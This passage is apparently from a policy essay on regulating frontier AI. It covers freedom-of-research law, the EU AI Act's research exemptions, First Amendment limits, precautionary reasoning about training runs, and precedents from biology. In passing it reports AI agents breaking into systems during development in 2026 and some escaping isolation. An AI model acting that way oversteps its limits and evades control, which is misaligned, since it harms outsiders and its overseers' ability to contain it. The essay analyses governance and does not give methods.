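The American and Chinese governments have made a small start. At the time of a state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported that the governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking an accident like the Hugging Face break-in for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

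In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a more ambitious "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, this would work only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

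Anthropic's loose model was the arms control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles of this kind and let each other's inspectors check. Inspectors could count missiles and watch their destruction, but counting the chips in a data centre would not show whether a developer had paused. Even the missile agreement broke down in 2019, when the United States left the treaty after accusing Russia of breaking it.

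## Freedom of research and precaution

A rule strict enough to bind every frontier developer could also block research by university groups and safety researchers. Many countries treat freedom of research as a right, so a government that limits AI development may have to defend the limit in court.

### What the right protects

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, obliges governments to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The United States has signed the treaty but never ratified it. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, explained in *General comment No. 25* (2020) that this freedom includes researchers' right to set up their own institutions, choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad, withdraw from projects they find unethical and, in principle,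 publish their results. The comment is not binding, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, but it can guide courts that interpret the treaty.

Under Article 13 of the European Union's binding Charter of Fundamental Rights, "scientific research shall be free of constraint". However, the official explanation, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reprints in *Article 13*, derives this right mainly from freedom of thought and expression. It allows the same limits on research that European human rights law allows on expression, for example to protect public safety.

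Free research also benefits people who don't do research themselves. It leads to discoveries that no official would have thought to ask for, and it lets outsiders correct mistakes, as Patterson did with the lead industry's research.

Open research can also correct the mistakes of a government's adversaries. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recall that physicists began to withhold nuclear research in 1940 for fear that Germany would use it. One withheld paper found that carbon would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The case for keeping dangerous AI methods secret is similar, but secrecy would also keep safety researchers from finding errors in those methods.

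### Methods and ideas

The UN committee accepts limits on research if a law sets them, they serve the general welfare, and no milder measure would be enough. It considers limits on the research process sometimes necessary, particularly to protect people who take part in experiments. But a government that limits the content of research faces "a strict burden of justification". A microbiologist may therefore be free to write about a lethal virus but still be required to grow it in a secure laboratory.

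A large training run resembles an experiment more than an idea, because it uses a lot of equipment and can harm outsiders, as Hugging Face discovered. A government could therefore justify limiting such runs more easily than banning discussion of how to do them. The distinction is imperfect, because researchers can answer some questions about large models only by training one, and a ban on training would prevent them from doing so.

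Companies that appeal to freedom of research have a weaker case than universities, since they keep many of their own methods secret. The committee thinks contracts that stop scientists from publishing should be reasonable and consistent with the public interest.

### The exemptions in the EU's AI Act

Article 2 of the AI Act contains two main exemptions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

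Wernick and Meding (2025) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the Act's research exemptions are narrower than researchers think. The major machine learning conferences encourage authors to publish their models and code. But supplying a model, even for free, can count as placing it on the market, so a university group that uploads one may lose its exemption. If the model is part of a high-risk system, such as one that selects job applicants, the group would then have to manage the system's risks and keep records throughout the system's life, or face a fine of up to €15 million. An open-source licence would not help, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems excludes high-risk ones.

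The strongest counter-argument is that the Act applies only to supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and publishing an academic paper is not a commercial activity. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act also covers public authorities as providers, so "commercial" must have a broad meaning. They accept that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities. The more likely harm is that cautious university lawyers will advise against publishing. The European Commission acknowledges that people have asked it for clearer guidance on the exemptions.

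A frontier developer that uses a model internally to develop its next product could hardly claim that science was the model's sole purpose. But the second exemption arguably applies while the developer is only training and testing the model, and this may be too generous. The intrusions by OpenAI's agents in 2026 began at that stage. The Act's duties to manage systemic risk also cover development, but they seem to depend on the developer eventually placing the model on the market or putting it into service.

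### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens. Whether the amendment protects AI development depends partly on whether software counts as speech.

In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching and publishing an algorithm he had written. The courts sided with him on source code, which programmers read, but an appeal court did not extend the protection to object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not a model's weights, because people don't use those billions of numbers to communicate ideas to each other. The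 *Bernstein* ruling binds no other court, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development, so he and Mark may overestimate how much regulation judges would allow.

**Licensing models.** If courts treated models as speech, a licensing system could still survive, but it would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify each refusal. The Commerce Department's letter suspending Claude Fable 5 would be a poor example to follow because it gave no detailed explanation.

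Whether the licence survived in court would also depend on what it examined. Courts are more lenient towards rules that ignore the content of speech. A compute threshold is therefore easier to defend than a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, although it is a worse measure of danger. A rule about content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Supreme Court found such an interest in 2010, when it upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. But judges do strike down AI laws that are too broad. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because they could discourage parody and satire.

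**Classifying research.** A law that made certain AI research secret would face a much harder test. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it.

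The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, and Mark and Scher see the Act as a model for AI. But when Congress passed the Act, the government had already seen what a nuclear bomb does. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that AI agents can cause harm, but hardly that they can cause irreparable harm. A court would also want to know how a particular paper would cause such harm.

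### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle holds that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. Its weak and strong versions lead to very different recommendations.

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that might be serious or irreversible. Few people object to this, but it doesn't specify which measures a government should take. The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 contains a strong version, under which activities should not proceed unless people fully understand their possible harmful effects.

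The UN committee's version of the precautionary principle requires governments to act when a policy may cause unacceptable harm, including harm that threatens human life or is serious and effectively irreversible. The committee says the principle applies more broadly to the uses of science than to research itself.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option. A new drug may have unknown side effects, so the principle forbids selling it. But withholding the drug may kill some patients, so the principle forbids that too. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they look at one set of risks and ignore the other.

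Sunstein proposes a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In such cases, officials may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided the precaution does not cost too much or create comparable dangers. They should also prefer the cheapest precaution that works.

### One decision: whether to permit a large training run

Suppose a developer asks for permission to train a model much more capable than any before it. An official can make two kinds of mistake.

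| | Permitting a run that proves dangerous | Refusing or delaying a run that would have been safe |
|---|---|---|
| People | Victims of attacks or accidents that the model causes or assists | Patients whose treatments arrive later, and others who would have benefited |
| Knowledge | A serious accident could lead to broad bans on useful research | Discoveries come later, including some about how to make such models safe |
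| Security | Thieves may obtain the model | Defenders get a weaker tool for finding software flaws, and a rival may train a similar model first |
| Chance to correct it | None, if the harm is irreversible | The run can start later, but people who died waiting cannot benefit |
| Who notices | Probably everyone | Hardly anyone, as with drugs that never reached the market |

The strong principle forbids the run because nobody fully understands what the model will be able to do. It also forbids refusing the run, because the losses in the last column are possible harms too. The weak principle allows the official to require precautions without proof of danger, but it does not determine how burdensome those precautions may be.

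An example with invented numbers shows why it is difficult to decide whether to delay a training run. The run would be worth $50 billion to society but might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. A six-month delay to improve security and monitoring would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of disaster.

| Chance of disaster if the run starts now | Start now | Delay, then start | Never start |
|---|---|---|---|
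| 0.1% | $45 billion | $37.5 billion | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | $15 billion | 0 |
| 5% | −$200 billion | −$85 billion | 0 |

Starting now is best if the chance of disaster is below 0.4 per cent, delaying is best if it is between 0.4 and 1.6 per cent, and not starting is best if it is higher. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, and experts who disagree by a factor of ten would recommend different policies.

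Sunstein's narrower principle is meant for this situation. Refusing would lose at most $50 billion, far less than $5 trillion, so the official should refuse until the developer has better controls. If the developer has them soon, the loss will be much less than $50 billion, because the run can still go ahead.

The principle gives no clear guidance if refusal could also end in catastrophe. If Amodei is right that authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI, the worst outcome of either choice is terrible, and the official has to estimate probabilities again. People can also imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, so the principle needs some standard of evidence, such as a smaller accident or a test in which the model showed a dangerous ability.

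### Three pauses in biology

Biologists and their governments have faced similar decisions about dangerous experiments.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Dangerous viruses, 2014–17 | Dangerous pathogens, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed it | Leading biologists, who asked their colleagues to hold back | The White House | President Trump, by executive order |
| What it stopped | Experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, or joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself | Federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread | 40 projects at first, and since July 2026 federal funding for seven kinds of experiment |
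| How it ended | A conference replaced it with safety rules | Officials replaced it with case-by-case review | It continues |

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear.

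The pause required little sacrifice because the biologists gave up only a few experiments, for about seven months, and could continue their other work. AI developers cannot separate dangerous work from the rest as easily, because the same pretraining produces both useful and dangerous abilities. They also have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, and some of the agents they tried to isolate in 2026 escaped.

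The funding pause of 2014 followed accidents with anthrax and influenza at American government laboratories. It affected about twenty projects, though the NIH soon let several resume. The government could only ask privately funded researchers to pause their work too. In December 2017 it began funding such work again, after review by a panel of officials.

The present policy is much broader than earlier rules, which relied mainly on lists. It applies to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. An experiment is prohibited if it could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of certain results, such as making an agent spread more easily. Less clear cases go to an independent panel. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

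Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes this flexibility because no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment. Other scientists worry about the vague wording. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

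Proposals to ban "superintelligent" AI have the same problem, because they would also define the forbidden work by its result. With a compute threshold, everyone knows in advance who is covered, but the rule may also restrict harmless training runs.

The American government cannot use funding to control frontier AI companies, and even in biology, Huxiu reports, it would need a new law to control privately funded research. The pathogen policy also keeps the distinction between methods and ideas. According to Wain-Hobson, it generally allows work that stays on a computer and applies once somebody makes the organism. AI could weaken that distinction by making it easier to turn a design into an organism. The White House plans to form a group of officials to monitor AI's use in biology.

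### Rules that restrict less research

Compute thresholds can exempt nearly all university research. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. Most university groups can't spend that much on one experiment. European chemicals law similarly has lighter rules for scientific research that uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions.

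A limit on training computation is better than exempting all universities, which would tempt companies to move risky training runs to a cooperative university. Mark and Scher also want approval rules to cover powerful models from universities. But such a limit would not cover a researcher who gives a powerful open-weight model a dangerous ability with a little extra training. It also doesn't solve the problem that Wernick and Meding describe, because the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems of any size.

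**Protected access** would help people who study the dangers of models they did not build. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may break the company's terms of use and lose their account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. A law could go further and require access. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms. AI researchers would also need access to older versions of a model so that others could repeat their experiments. Somebody other than the company should choose the researchers, because a company could keep out its critics.

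**Advancing protective research first** avoids much of the conflict, because funding one kind of research does not forbid another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this approach in 2002 under the name "differential technological development". He argued that societies should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Suppose a new kind of cyberattack will be possible in 12 months, but a defence will take 18. Speeding up the defence by six months would close the gap just as delaying the attack by six months would, but without restricting anyone.

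Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview followed this idea by letting defenders repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. But much protective research also has dangerous uses. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Conversely, Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting a model's offensive abilities may make it less useful. Funding is therefore easiest to justify for work that helps defenders much more than attackers, such as vaccines or better monitoring of AI agents.

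### Open-weight models as research tools

Many researchers reply that limiting open-weight models would damage the research that makes AI safer. With the weights, they can study how a model works internally, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments exactly. They can't count on this with a hosted model, which its provider can change or withdraw. OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-4o within days in 2025, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 would have interrupted any study that depended on it.

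This is a good argument against restricting all open-weight models, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable. Researchers can study many questions on models that are a year or two behind the frontier, and nobody proposes to recall those. To study problems that appear only in the newest models, a developer could first let outside researchers work with the weights on secure computers, then publish the weights later if the tests and experience with the hosted model were reassuring. Hospitals and statistical offices already share confidential records this way. But this kind of access is slower than a download, and it would probably exclude many students and researchers in poorer countries, who can now work on an open-weight model without asking anyone's permission.
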